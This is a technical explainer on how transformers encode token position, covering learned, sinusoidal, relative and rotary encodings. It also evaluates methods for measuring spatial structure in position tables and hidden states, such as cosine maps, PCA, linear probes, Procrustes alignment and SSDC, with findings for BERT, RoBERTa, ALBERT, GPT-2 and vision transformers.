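# Learned position embeddings and attention maps in transformers: do they reveal spatial structure?

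## How a transformer is told where its tokens are

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a whole sequence at once and passes information between all of its items. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models and many image models now use it. Its central operation, attention, ignores the order of the items, so the model has to get the order some other way. One common solution is a table, learned during training, that holds one vector of numbers for each position. The model adds each vector to the item at that position.

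Anyone with a copy of the trained model can inspect its table of learned position vectors to see whether neighbouring positions have similar vectors, or whether the vectors reflect the rows and columns of an image. Researchers ask similar questions about the attention patterns that these vectors help to produce. The answers depend on what the vectors do inside the model and on what "spatial structure" means.

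### From tokens to attention maps

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vision transformer cuts an image into small squares, called patches, and treats each patch as a token. Both models then turn each token into a vector, called the token's embedding.

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call each token's running vector the residual stream. Every layer takes a linear projection of that vector as its input and adds its output back to the vector. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. A position vector added before the first layer therefore stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

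Feed-forward layers process each token's vector separately, with the same weights at every position. Only attention layers move information between tokens. Write the vectors of $n$ tokens as the rows of a matrix $X$. An attention head multiplies $X$ by three learned matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, to get a query, a key and a value for each token (the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$), and then computes

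$$S = \frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad A = \mathrm{softmax}(S), \qquad \text{output} = AV,$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. The entry $S_{ij}$ is the attention score of token $i$ for token $j$, the scaled product of one token's query and the other's key. Softmax exponentiates every score in a row and divides by the row's total, which leaves positive weights that sum to 1. The resulting table of weights, $A$, is the attention map. Its row $i$ gives the share of each token's value that goes into the update for token $i$. A layer runs several heads side by side, each with its own map.

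### Why attention alone ignores order

The formula contains no term for where a token stands. To see what follows from that, let $P$ be a permutation matrix, so that $PX$ holds the same tokens in a different order. The queries, keys and values become $PQ$, $PK$ and $PV$, and the scores become $PSP^\top$. Softmax works row by row, so the map becomes $PAP^\top$, and the output is

$$PAP^\top PV = PAV,$$

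because $P^\top P$ is the identity. Reordering the input reorders the output in the same way and changes nothing else. The name for this property is permutation equivariance. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) sets out the proof for one layer, and Cirrincione (2026), in *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers*, extends it by induction to a whole stack.

The token "bit" therefore gets exactly the same vector in "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". An image classifier with this property would give the same answer after someone shuffled the picture's patches. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) states that such a model can recognise a formal language (a set of strings) only if the language contains every reordering of each of its strings.

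The limit shows up in practice in masked language models, which fill in blanked-out words using the text on both sides. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (Haviv, Ram and colleagues, 2022) reports that a model with a learned position table reached a perplexity of 4.06 (perplexity measures prediction error, and 1 is perfect). Without any position signal, the model got no lower than 147.18.

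Cirrincione states the theorem too broadly, for any transformer without a position signal. Language models such as GPT-2 predict the next token and must not use later ones, so they set $S_{ij}$ to minus infinity whenever $j$ comes after $i$, and softmax turns those entries into zeros. This causal mask is fixed to positions in the sequence, so reordering the tokens moves the scores but leaves the mask in place, and the cancellation above fails. *Transformer Dissection* (2019) contains a formal proposition that attention with this mask is not permutation equivariant.

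Irie (2025), in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?*, compares the sequences (a, b, c) and (b, a, c). In the first layer, c attends to the set {a, b, c} either way, so its output is identical and a single-layer model makes the same prediction after both. But the first layer's output for a differs, because a attends only to itself in the first sequence and to both b and itself in the second. In a second layer, c therefore averages over different vectors, and its output can differ too.

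A causal model with two or more layers can infer token order without a table of position embeddings, and trained models do. Haviv and colleagues trained language models of 1.3 billion parameters with a causal mask and no position signal, and got a perplexity of 13.10, against 13.05 with a learned table. They then trained probes, small separate networks that predict a token's position from its vector. In the first layer, the probe did no better than chance. Within four layers it could locate tokens roughly, and by the middle of the network it did about as well as on the model with a table. They conjecture that the mask lets the model estimate how many tokens precede each one. For example, a head that spreads its attention evenly over $i$ available tokens gives each a weight of $1/i$, so the weight on a recognisable first token shrinks along the sequence and could indicate position.

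GPT-2's position table is harder to interpret because the causal mask also gives the model information about token order. In a masked language model or a vision transformer, the position signal is the only source of that information.

### The learned table and the sinusoidal formula

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a maximum sequence length of 1,024 tokens, and its smallest version uses vectors of 768 numbers, according to Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation. The smallest version's position table is therefore a matrix of 1,024 rows and 768 columns. OpenAI's code, a copy of which is on DagsHub, fills the table with random draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01. This initial scale affects what one can later read in the table. For the token at position $t$, the code looks up row $t$ and adds it to the token's embedding. Training then adjusts the rows along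 with all the other weights.

The vision transformer (ViT) of Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, uses the same method. It cuts an image of $H$ by $W$ pixels into patches of $P$ by $P$ pixels, which gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. ViT-B/16 uses patches 16 pixels wide, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives a grid of 14 by 14, or 196 patches. The model puts a "class token" in front, from which it later predicts the label, so the table has 197 rows, again of 768 numbers each.

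The patches enter as a list, row by row from the top left. Patch 15 lies directly below patch 1, but the model receives only the list, and the position vectors for those two patches start as unrelated random numbers. Rows 5 and 6 of GPT-2's table also start as unrelated random numbers. Neither the code nor the training objective contains any term that pulls the vectors of neighbours together. Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that their table initially holds no information about the two-dimensional layout, and that the model has to learn every spatial relation between patches from scratch.

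In image models, any grid in a trained position table must come from the images, in which nearby patches tend to resemble each other. Because the transformer is equivariant, scrambling the patches of every training image with one fixed permutation would leave it with the same learning problem, except that the rows of its table would be renamed. The starting rows are independent draws from one distribution, so no ordering of them is initially favored, and training should produce the same table with its rows scrambled. The argument is weaker for GPT-2, because the causal mask distinguishes position 5 from position 6, but even there nothing requires the two positions' vectors to be similar.

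Dosovitskiy and colleagues add grid structure by hand in one case. When they fine-tune a model on larger images, which have more patches, they stretch the old table to the new size by two-dimensional interpolation. A table taken from such a model will therefore look smoother than training alone made it.

Vaswani and colleagues used a fixed formula instead of a learned table. For position $t$ and vectors of length $d$, the entries come in pairs,

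$$PE_{t,2m} = \sin(\omega_m t), \qquad PE_{t,2m+1} = \cos(\omega_m t), \qquad \omega_m = 10000^{-2m/d},$$

with wavelengths that run from about 6 positions to about 63,000. Here order is present by design. The dot product of the vectors for positions $s$ and $t$ is $\sum_m \cos(\omega_m(s-t))$, which depends only on how far apart they are. Moving $k$ places along the sequence rotates each pair of entries by a fixed angle $\omega_m k$, and Vaswani and colleagues chose the formula in the hope that this would make it easy for the model to attend by relative position. They also tried a learned table, and translation quality was nearly identical. They kept the sinusoids because a formula can supply vectors for positions beyond those in training, whereas a table simply runs out of rows.

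Learned or fixed, these are both absolute encodings: each position has its own vector, and the model adds it to the token. Its effect on attention is easy to write out for the first layer if one leaves normalisation aside. With $x_i$ for the content of token $i$, $p_i$ for its position vector and $M = W_Q W_K^\top$, the score before scaling is

$$(x_i + p_i)\,M\,(x_j + p_j)^\top = x_i M x_j^\top + x_i M p_j^\top + p_i M x_j^\top + p_i M p_j^\top.$$

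Shi, Birsak and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry without Position?*, use this expansion to separate content from position. The last term is the same for every input, and a purely positional pattern in an attention map would come from it. The two middle terms mix content and position. They argue that these terms tend to be small on average, assuming that content vectors average to about zero, which they acknowledge is an approximation.

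### Relative and rotary encodings

A relative encoding adds a number to each attention score and leaves the tokens unchanged. The number depends only on the offset between the two tokens, so the score becomes $S_{ij} + b(j-i)$. The function $b$ can be a learned list with one entry per offset, or a fixed rule. ALiBi, a scheme for language models, uses a penalty proportional to distance. The image models BEiT and Swin Transformer also use relative encodings. Such a model has no position vectors, but one can plot $b$ against distance.

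Rotary encoding, or RoPE, works on queries and keys. It splits each of them into pairs of numbers, treats every pair as a point in the plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. Take a single pair with rotation speed $\theta$, and write $R_\alpha$ for a rotation by the angle $\alpha$. The product of a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$ is then

$$(R_{i\theta}\,q)^\top (R_{j\theta}\,k) = q^\top R_{(j-i)\theta}\,k,$$

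so the two absolute positions drop out and only the offset remains. Different pairs rotate at different speeds, much like the wavelengths in the sinusoidal formula. DINOv3, a large image model, uses this method. There is no table to inspect, since the angles come from a fixed rule.

The schemes also differ in how position information spreads through the model. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that absolute encodings enter before the model computes queries, keys and values, so the values carry position as well. ALiBi and rotary encoding act only on the attention scores, so position information reaches the residual stream of those models only indirectly, through the attention weights.

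### Four claims about spatial structure

The statement that a model has "interpretable spatial structure" can mean at least four things, and they need different evidence.

1. Different positions have distinct vectors.
2. A probe can decode position from the model's vectors.
3. Distances between the vectors match distances in the data.
4. The model uses that structure.

Claim 1 is easy to satisfy, since even a table of random numbers does so before training begins. Cirrincione proves that the best possible table never gives two positions the same vector if different positions tend to hold different tokens, swapping two positions makes predictions worse, and the attention weights do not erase the difference. The theorem holds all the model's other weights fixed and applies only to the global optimum, which training may not reach. It also implies nothing about which vectors lie close together.

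Claim 2 can also be true of a table that has no order. The 196 patch vectors of an untrained ViT-B/16 are random points in 768 dimensions, so with probability one they are linearly independent. Some linear formula therefore returns the exact row and column of every patch, even though the vectors are noise. A probe starts to reveal order only when it succeeds on positions it was not trained on. Haviv and colleagues also decoded position from models that have no position table.

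Claim 3 concerns the arrangement itself, and is probably close to what most people mean when they say a model has "learned the grid". It leaves open which distances the vectors should match. These could be steps along the sequence or distances across the rows and columns of an image. Cirrincione prefers a statistical distance, which compares how often each token occurs at one position and at another. These distances can differ. If a corpus consists of passages cut at arbitrary points, positions 500 and 900 will hold nearly the same mix of words, though they are 400 steps apart. Sinusoidal vectors have a regular geometry by construction, so confirming claim 3 is a discovery only when the table is learned.

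Inspecting the table cannot establish claim 4. Cirrincione warns that a table may faithfully reproduce the distances in a corpus without improving accuracy. The score formula shows one way this can happen. Attention uses $p_i M p_j^\top$, so if $M$ suppresses the directions in which the position vectors form a grid, the grid has no effect on that head. Testing whether a model uses the structure requires changing something and observing how the model's behaviour changes. When Haviv and colleagues shuffled the words before a target token in their model without a position signal, the loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11. This is good evidence that the model depends on word order, but it does not show whether distances between internal vectors play any part. Shi and colleagues intervene on the encoding itself by zeroing or shuffling it. Zeroing an absolute encoding removes the position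 vectors, while shuffling keeps every vector distinct and breaks only the match between vectors and positions.

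## Ways to measure order and grid structure in vectors

Nobody can see a grid in 768 columns of raw numbers, so researchers reduce a position table to a picture or a score. Each method loses some information, and a table can look orderly by one measure and random by another. An example with nine positions is small enough to work out by hand.

Take a 3 by 3 grid and six vectors of length 1, all at right angles to one another: $a_1, a_2, a_3$ for the rows and $b_1, b_2, b_3$ for the columns. The position in row $r$ and column $c$ gets the vector $p_{rc} = a_r + b_c$. Call this the grid table. Now number its vectors 1 to 9 in reading order and deal them out again as

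| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 6 | 7 | 2 |
| 8 | 3 | 4 |

In this shuffled table, any two vectors that used to share a row or column no longer share either. A third table, the unrelated table, gives each of the nine positions a vector at right angles to the other eight, which is roughly what random starting values produce in 768 dimensions.

### Cosine similarity maps

The cosine similarity of two position vectors is their dot product divided by their lengths,

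$$C_{ij} = \frac{p_i \cdot p_j}{\lVert p_i\rVert\,\lVert p_j\rVert}.$$

Every vector in the grid table has squared length 2. Two vectors in the same row share $a_r$, so their dot product is 1 and their cosine is 0.5, and the same holds for columns. Vectors that share neither a row nor a column have a cosine of 0. The cosines of one position with all the others therefore form a cross when plotted on the grid. In the shuffled table, the cosines are 0 along the row and column and 0.5 everywhere else.

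In the cross pattern, a position in row 1 is exactly as similar to one in row 3 as to one in row 2. The table records which row a patch is in, but not that row 2 lies between rows 1 and 3. If it also recorded the order of the rows, the arms of the cross would fade with distance.

Cosines between independent random vectors of 768 numbers average 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{768}$, or about 0.036. The 196 patches of a ViT-B/16 form 19,110 pairs, and the largest cosine among that many random pairs would be about 0.15. An isolated bright spot of 0.1 on a cosine map is therefore not evidence of structure, but a smooth band of 0.1 would be. *Weierstrass Positional Encoding for Vision Transformers* (2026) plots a learnable position table before training, and the map looks like noise apart from the diagonal.

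A component that all the vectors share can hide the pattern. If the same vector, of squared length 18 and at right angles to the rest, is added to all nine entries of the grid table, the cosines of 0.5 and 0 become 0.95 and 0.9, and the map looks almost uniformly bright. Subtracting the mean vector before computing the cosines removes this effect, but it also changes the original values to 0.25 and −0.5, so readers need to know whether the mean was subtracted.

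### Principal components and singular values

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. It subtracts the mean vector from every row of the table and computes the singular value decomposition of the result. The share of the variance along direction $k$ is $s_k^2 / \sum_j s_j^2$, where $s_k$ is the $k$-th singular value.

The grid table has four components with 25% of the variance each, two for the rows and two for the columns. The usual scatter plot shows only the first two components. Since all four are tied, which two come first is arbitrary, and the plot may show three clumps or no clear pattern instead of a grid.

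PCA also doesn't use the information about which vector belongs to which position. The shuffled table has the same singular values and the same cloud of points, with only the labels on the points changed. A steep drop in the singular values shows that a table uses few dimensions, but it doesn't show whether the vectors are in order.

Position vectors can encode order even when they span many dimensions. The row-plus-column construction on a 14 by 14 grid encodes every row and column perfectly, and it has 26 equal components, each with about 3.8% of the variance. The first component of 196 random vectors of 768 numbers has about 1.2%. Wang and Chen (2020), in *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?*, add up the largest eigenvalues of language models' position tables, on the reasoning that positions on a line should not need many dimensions.

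Variance is also a poor guide to information. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a model whose PCA plot collapses almost to a line, although a probe can still decode position. PCA also produces wave patterns from almost any smooth data, so waves in a plot are weak evidence for anything beyond smoothness.

### Linear probes

A linear probe predicts a position from a vector $h$ as $\hat y = w \cdot h + b$, with $w$ and $b$ fitted to examples. The target may be a place in the sequence, a row or a column. A classifier version picks one of 196 patches. Researchers usually score the numerical version by

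$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y-\hat y)^2}{\sum (y-\bar y)^2},$$

which is 0 for a probe that always guesses the average and 1 for a perfect one. Chance for the classifier is 0.5% on exact patches and 7.1% on the 14 rows. On a table of 512 positions, always guessing the middle gives an average error of 128 positions.

A linear probe can read the row number exactly from the grid table. It can also do so from the unrelated table, because that table's vectors are linearly independent. Only testing the probe on a held-out position distinguishes the two tables. In the grid table, $p_{11} = p_{12} + p_{21} - p_{22}$, so a linear probe that fits the other eight positions must assign $p_{11}$ to row $1 + 2 - 2 = 1$, which is correct. In the unrelated table, the held-out vector is at right angles to the other eight, so least squares (taking the smallest weights that fit) predicts the average of their row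 numbers.

Wang and Chen had this problem with 512 vectors of 768 numbers each, and used five-fold cross-validation, fitting the probe on four fifths of the positions and testing it on the rest. If the split is random, though, most test positions have close neighbours in the training set, so the probe can predict them well even if the table is only locally smooth. Leaving out a whole stretch of positions is a harder test. A probe trained on rows 1 and 2 of the grid table places row 3 at 1.5, because the table contains no order among rows.

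Probes on hidden states, the vectors inside the model, can be tested on held-out positions or held-out images. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi and colleagues, 2026) splits the data for its row and column probes by image. Such probes are trained on every position, so their success shows that position can be read across images, but not that neighbouring positions have vectors that are close together. *What DINO saw* (2026) instead fits probes on a random subset of patches and scores them on held-out regions. It repeats the test on textures and white noise, which have no typical top or bottom.

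A failed probe is also hard to interpret. As *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out, the information may be there in a form that a linear probe cannot recover. Sometimes the target itself is unsuitable for a linear probe. Wang and Chen tried to predict the distance $|i-j|$ from two position vectors by linear regression, found it too hard, and switched to predicting which position comes first. If the input was the two vectors side by side, the regression could not have predicted distance exactly from any embedding table, because its output is a sum $f(i) + g(j)$. For that sum to be 0 whenever $i = j$, it must have the form $f(i) - f(j)$, which changes sign when the positions swap, whereas a distance does not.

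Finally, a probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information it finds, because later layers may not read the direction $w$. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tests this in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model, with a probe that distinguishes true from false statements. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing an equal number that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

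*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that, in vision transformers that count objects, the patches a probe can read the count from aren't always the ones that affect the answer. In the final layer, a probe can read the count from the object patches, but those patches no longer affect the answer. In the middle layers, the object patches do affect the answer, but the probe reads the count from them poorly. Neither experiment is about position, but the same reasoning applies, so whether a probe can decode position from a vector doesn't establish whether the model uses it.

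### Procrustes alignment to a reference table

When researchers know the true layout, they can build a reference table $T$ from it and measure how close the learned table $P$ is to $T$. Comparing the two entry by entry would be a mistake, because the axes of a learned table are arbitrary. If $R$ is a rotation or reflection, then $(PR)(PR)^\top = PP^\top$, so replacing $P$ with $PR$ leaves every dot product, cosine, singular value and SSDC score (a correlation defined below) unchanged. If we also apply $R$ to the token embeddings and multiply the matrices applied to them by $R^\top$, the queries and keys stay the same, normalisation layers aside. Random starting values favour no direction, so two training runs can learn the same grid in differently rotated forms.

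Procrustes alignment removes this freedom by finding the best $R$. One takes the singular value decomposition $P^\top T = U\Sigma V^\top$ and sets $R = UV^\top$. The squared distance that remains is

$$\min_R \lVert PR - T\rVert_F^2 = \lVert P\rVert_F^2 + \lVert T\rVert_F^2 - 2\lVert P^\top T\rVert_*,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values. A rotation cannot undo a shift or a change of scale. *The Curse of Low Task Diversity* (2022) gives this as the reason to centre both tables and divide each by its Frobenius norm first. The result then lies between 0 and 2. A small value also says something about probes: *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) proves that the normalised distance bounds how far apart the signals decoded from two representations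 can be on average.

The scale from 0 to 2 is misleading without a baseline. Measured against the grid table, the shuffled table scores 2. The unrelated table contains no grid but scores only 0.59, because a rotation in many dimensions can bring unrelated vectors much closer to any target. A distance of 0.5 would therefore be weak evidence of a grid here, and a study should report the value for an untrained table of the same size.

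Another useful baseline is the distance between models that differ only in their random seed. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, deleted principal components from the last layer of the language model BERT, smallest first. They had to delete about 85% of the components before the Procrustes distance from the original layer exceeded the distance between seeds. By then the accuracy of a sentiment probe had fallen from 80% to 70%. Procrustes still did well overall compared with the other measures they tested, but it is not very sensitive to directions with small variance.

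A more basic problem is that, without normalisation, the distance between two tables mixes the lengths of their vectors with their layout. *Learning positional encodings in transformers depends on initialization* (Ito, Cocchi and colleagues, 2024) aligned learned tables for a 4 by 4 puzzle with a two-dimensional sinusoidal table, then took the L2 distance (the square root of the sum of squared differences), and it describes no rescaling. The sinusoidal table has 16 vectors of 160 numbers and a Frobenius norm of about 36. A table of random numbers with standard deviation 0.2 has a norm of about 10, so its distance from the sinusoidal table is at most about 46. With standard deviation 2, the norm is about 101 and the distance is at least about 65, however the vectors are arranged. The smaller table is therefore closer to the sinusoidal table before any training than a perfect grid scaled up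 to a norm of 101 would be. Training changes the lengths, but the unscaled distance still depends on them.

In an experiment on brain recordings, Ito and colleagues also describe aligning the vectors of different positions within one table before measuring the distance between them, arguing that the dimensions of two positions' vectors need not correspond. But all rows of a table share the same axes, because the model applies the same weights to each row. Taken literally, the alignment would leave only the difference in the vectors' lengths to measure, since a rotation can turn any single vector to point in the same direction as any other.

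### Splitting hidden states into mean, position and content

Deeper in the network there is no table to inspect, and a model with rotary encoding has none anywhere. One can still estimate what each position contributes on average. Run many inputs through the model and write $h_{c,t}$ for the hidden state of input $c$ at position $t$. Then

$$\mu = \operatorname{mean}_{c,t} h_{c,t}, \qquad \mathrm{pos}_t = \operatorname{mean}_{c} h_{c,t} - \mu, \qquad \mathrm{content}_{c,t} = h_{c,t} - \mu - \mathrm{pos}_t.$$

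Song and Zhong (2024) introduced this split for language models in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*. They further divide the content part into an average for each text and a remainder. Each layer's vectors $\mathrm{pos}_t$ form a new table, and all the tools above apply to it.

The name "position component" is slightly misleading, because the component includes everything that varies with position on average, whatever the cause. Photographs tend to have sky at the top, so the average top patch differs from the average bottom patch even in a model that receives no position signal. Conversely, if a model encodes position differently for different kinds of content, part of that encoding ends up in the content component. The averages also need enough inputs, because halving their noise takes four times as many. Song and Zhong used 6,400 text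 sequences.

*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition* applies the split to vision transformers and checks it with linear probes, which predict position from the content component only at chance level. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because subtracting $\mathrm{pos}_t$ guarantees the result, apart from sampling error on new images. The subtraction gives the content component an average of zero at every position, so on the data used for the averages, the best linear classifier ignores its input. A nonlinear probe could still predict position if, for instance, the content vectors were more spread out at the centre of the image than at its edge.

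### Spatial similarity distance correlation

Cosine maps leave the judgement to the eye. Mannes (2026), in *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers*, turns it into a number, the spatial similarity distance correlation (SSDC):

$$\mathrm{SSDC} = \rho\bigl(\{C_{ij}\}_{i<j},\; \{-D_{ij}\}_{i<j}\bigr).$$

Here $C_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of two patches' vectors, $D_{ij}$ is the number of rows plus the number of columns between them, and $\rho$ is Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks instead of raw values. A score of 1 means that nearer pairs are always more similar.

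The grid table has 36 pairs and an SSDC of 0.78, short of 1 mainly because similarity does not decrease with distance along a row or column. The shuffled table scores −0.78, which is unusually low for a shuffle. Over all shuffles of the nine vectors, the average SSDC is exactly 0 and the standard deviation is about 0.18, so a single shuffle is a poor baseline on a grid this small. For random vectors on a 14 by 14 grid, the standard deviation is only about 0.007.

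SSDC uses ranks, so it does not measure how strong the pattern is. It also gives little weight to close neighbours, since only 364 of the 19,110 pairs on a 14 by 14 grid are adjacent. A table in which each patch resembled its immediate neighbours and was otherwise random would score about 0.06, though its cosine map would show clear local structure.

The main difficulty with hidden states is that neighbouring patches of a photograph look alike, so their vectors are similar before the model has learned anything. Mannes measured SSDC in untrained vision transformers without any position signal and got 0.57 to 0.64. A raw SSDC of 0.6 on ordinary images is therefore no evidence of a learned grid.

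### The permutation control

To separate the effect of position signals from that of patch content, Mannes shuffles the contents of the patches at inference and leaves the position signals in place. With an absolute encoding, the token at position $i$ enters the model as $x_{\pi(i)} + p_i$, where $\pi$ is a random permutation. Neighboring positions, such as 5 and 6, then hold patches from unrelated parts of the picture. If their vectors are still more similar than those of distant positions, the extra similarity must come from the position signal. In models trained without position signals, SSDC falls to nearly 0 after shuffling.

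Mannes and colleagues add a floor, which is the same measurement with the position signal also removed. For rotary models they report $(\text{observed} - \text{floor})/(\text{intact} - \text{floor})$, which is 0 at the floor and 1 for the unmodified model. But a scrambled photograph is unlike anything in the training data, so the control shows what the position signal can do on strange inputs, which may differ from what it does on normal ones. Mannes and colleagues treat the control as an indicator, not a clean separation of position from content.

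Even under the control, a drop in SSDC does not measure how much position information a model has lost. When Mannes and colleagues switched off all the rotations that encode rows in one rotary model, SSDC fell from 0.469 to 0.159 and a row probe's accuracy fell to chance. When they switched off the same number of rotations at random, SSDC fell further, to 0.050, yet probes still identified the row and the column about 40% of the time. SSDC also became less sensitive on larger images. At 320 by 320 pixels, it barely distinguished two attention heads whose removal lowered the model's accuracy by 7 and 3 points.

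They also permuted the position table in four models with learned absolute encodings. Two layers into the network, a probe still identified the exact position at least 99.9% of the time, but SSDC fell from between 0.47 and 0.76 to 0.01 or less. Each position still had its own fixed vector, but neighbouring positions no longer had similar vectors.

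## What the position tables of language models look like

In 2020, Wang and Chen published one of the first systematic comparisons of learned position tables. They compared the tables of three publicly available language models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and used the sinusoidal table of Vaswani and colleagues as a reference. BERT and RoBERTa are masked language models with 512 positions each, and RoBERTa uses BERT's architecture with a revised training procedure. Wang and Chen used only the first 512 rows of GPT-2's table to match the other two models.

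### Recovering position from the table

They fitted a linear regression to predict a position from its vector, and a logistic regression (a linear classifier) to predict which of two positions comes first.

| Table | Mean error of predicted position | Pairs put in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 34.14 | 19.72% |
| RoBERTa | 6.06 | 7.23% |
| GPT-2 | 1.03 | 1.56% |
| Sinusoid | 0.0 | 5.08% |

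Wang and Chen conclude that GPT-2 learns absolute positions and that the two masked models do not. The second claim is too strong even for BERT, whose table contains rough information about order. Its error of 34 is well below the 128 of a constant guess, and it orders pairs more accurately than chance, which would get half of them wrong.

GPT-2's low error may require much less order than it seems to. Suppose vectors $d$ positions apart in a table have a cosine similarity of $e^{-d/10}$. Neighbours have a cosine of 0.90, but positions 50 apart have less than 0.01, so the table has no long-range structure. If a random fifth of the 512 positions is held out and a linear regression is fitted to the rest by least squares with the smallest possible weights, it predicts a held-out position almost entirely from the nearest fitted positions on either side. If these are $l$ and $r$ steps away, the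 prediction is too close to the middle of the sequence by about $lr/200$ of the position's distance from the middle. The product $lr$ averages about 1.6 and the average distance from the middle is 128, so the mean error is about 1, similar to GPT-2's. If the cosine is $e^{-d/4}$ instead, the error is about 6, similar to RoBERTa's.

Wang and Chen do not say whether they shuffled the positions before dividing them into five folds. If each fold was about 102 consecutive positions, the imaginary table would have an error well above 100, and GPT-2's 1.03 would be strong evidence of order across long stretches. If they shuffled, the result shows only that nearby positions have similar vectors.

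*What has the positional "embedding" learned?*, an earlier blog post from January 2020, has the same problem because it fitted a regression on the even positions and tested it on the odd ones, so nearly every test position had both its neighbours in the training set. GPT-2 did well and BERT did badly beyond position 400. But BERT did almost as badly when the post fitted the regression on all 512 positions. With 768 weights and 512 points, an exact fit exists unless the vectors are linearly dependent, so at least part of BERT's error there probably came from a regression that had not finished training. GPT-2's result is more informative, because a linear formula cannot in general fit 1,024 positions exactly.

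The ordering test has a different flaw. GPT-2's lower error does not show that its table represents order better than the sinusoidal table does. A linear formula recovers position exactly from the sinusoidal table, so subtracting the formula's outputs for two positions would order every pair correctly. If the classifier's input was the two vectors side by side, the sinusoidal table's 5.08% error must come from how Wang and Chen fitted the classifier. Over 512 positions, the slowest sine in the table rises only from 0 to about 0.05, so reading position from it takes very large weights, which a classifier may not reach.

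### What BERT and RoBERTa learn

Wang and Chen saw periodic bands in the cosine similarity maps for GPT-2 and the sinusoid. BERT's map showed only that nearby positions are similar, and RoBERTa's looked much the same, with some further pattern close to the diagonal. BERT's map also has a visible break at position 128. Its developers trained it first on sequences of 128 tokens and later on sequences of 512. The short sequences took up 90% of the training steps (Yamamoto and Matsuzaki, 2023, *Absolute Position Embedding Learns Sinusoid-like Waves for Attention Based on Relative Position*), so rows beyond the break got updates in only 10% of the steps. RoBERTa trained on 512 tokens throughout and has no break.

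Wang and Chen attribute the difference between the models to their training tasks. A masked model has text on both sides of a gap, so nearby words may be enough to fill it, and the model needs only information about which tokens are close. They argue that a model predicting the next token has less context and needs more exact positions.

To test this, they trained new models that started with the old position tables and random values for all other weights. They then gave token $i$ row $4i$ of the table instead of row $i$, which keeps the rows in order but means adjacent tokens no longer get neighbouring rows. On Wikitext-103, a corpus of Wikipedia text, perplexity rose from 12.45 to 323.12 with BERT's table and from 12.61 to 14.44 with RoBERTa's. With GPT-2's table it barely changed, from 25.83 to 25.74.

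This evidence is weaker than it looks. The texts were 128 tokens long, so three quarters of the rows used in the BERT test lay beyond the break at 128, where BERT's table had little training. RoBERTa, whose table has no such region, lost little performance. Haviv and colleagues found that a causal model does nearly as well with no position table, so this change might do little harm to GPT-2 whatever its table contained.

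BERT's table also has more long-range structure than the similarity map suggests. Yamamoto and Matsuzaki treated each column of a position table as a signal along the sequence and used a Fourier transform to find its frequencies. RoBERTa, two versions of BERT (English and Japanese) and the multilingual model XLM-R all had peaks at particular frequencies. In RoBERTa, the fastest waves repeated about every 8 or 9 tokens. GPT-2's table had only slow waves, with periods longer than about 51 tokens. A sequence of ordinary word embeddings had no peaks.

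Wennberg and Henter (2024), in *Learned Transformer Position Embeddings Have a Low-Dimensional Structure*, applied PCA to 12 position tables from BERT and ALBERT, a more compact relative of BERT. In the BERT models, 7 to 10 components held half the variance of the position vectors, compared with 164 to 238 for the word embeddings. Wang and Chen had reported that BERT's table needs very many dimensions to reach a high share of the variance. The two findings are compatible because, in the base-size BERT models, the top 10 components hold 62% to 64% of the variance and the rest is spread thinly over hundreds of directions.

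ALBERT's tables are more regular. In albert-base-v2, ten components hold nearly all the variance, in pairs that behave like a sine and a cosine. The main frequencies are 1, 5, 15 and 49 cycles over the 512 positions. The positions trace almost a full circle when plotted on the first two components.

Positions 0 and 511 lie off that circle. Wennberg and Henter point out that position 0 always holds the same special token, so adding any vector to that position's row and subtracting it from the token's embedding would leave the model's input unchanged. They give the same reason for position 511, which always holds a separator token. The argument is less exact there, because separators also occur in the middle of BERT's inputs, and changing their embedding would change those inputs too.

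### The GPT-2 helix

In the smallest GPT-2, three principal components hold about 90% of the variance of the position table. Plotted in those three dimensions, the positions form a helix. With the mean subtracted and $t$ counted from the middle of the sequence, an idealised version is

$$p_t \approx (r\cos\omega t,\; r\sin\omega t,\; ct).$$

In a helix, two components trace a circle while the third changes steadily, so positions one full turn apart have different vectors. The dot product of the vectors for positions $s$ and $t$ is $r^2\cos\omega(s-t) + c^2 st$. The first term rises and falls with the distance between the positions, so a helix would also produce bands on a similarity map.

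The plot alone is weak evidence, because PCA also produces waves from a random walk, where each vector is the previous one plus fresh noise. The first three components of such a walk hold about 83% of the variance. The raw cosine similarities are better evidence. Luo and Love (2025), in *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, averaged the cosine similarity between GPT-2's position vectors at each distance and found a smooth oscillation, whereas in a random walk similarity would only decline with distance.

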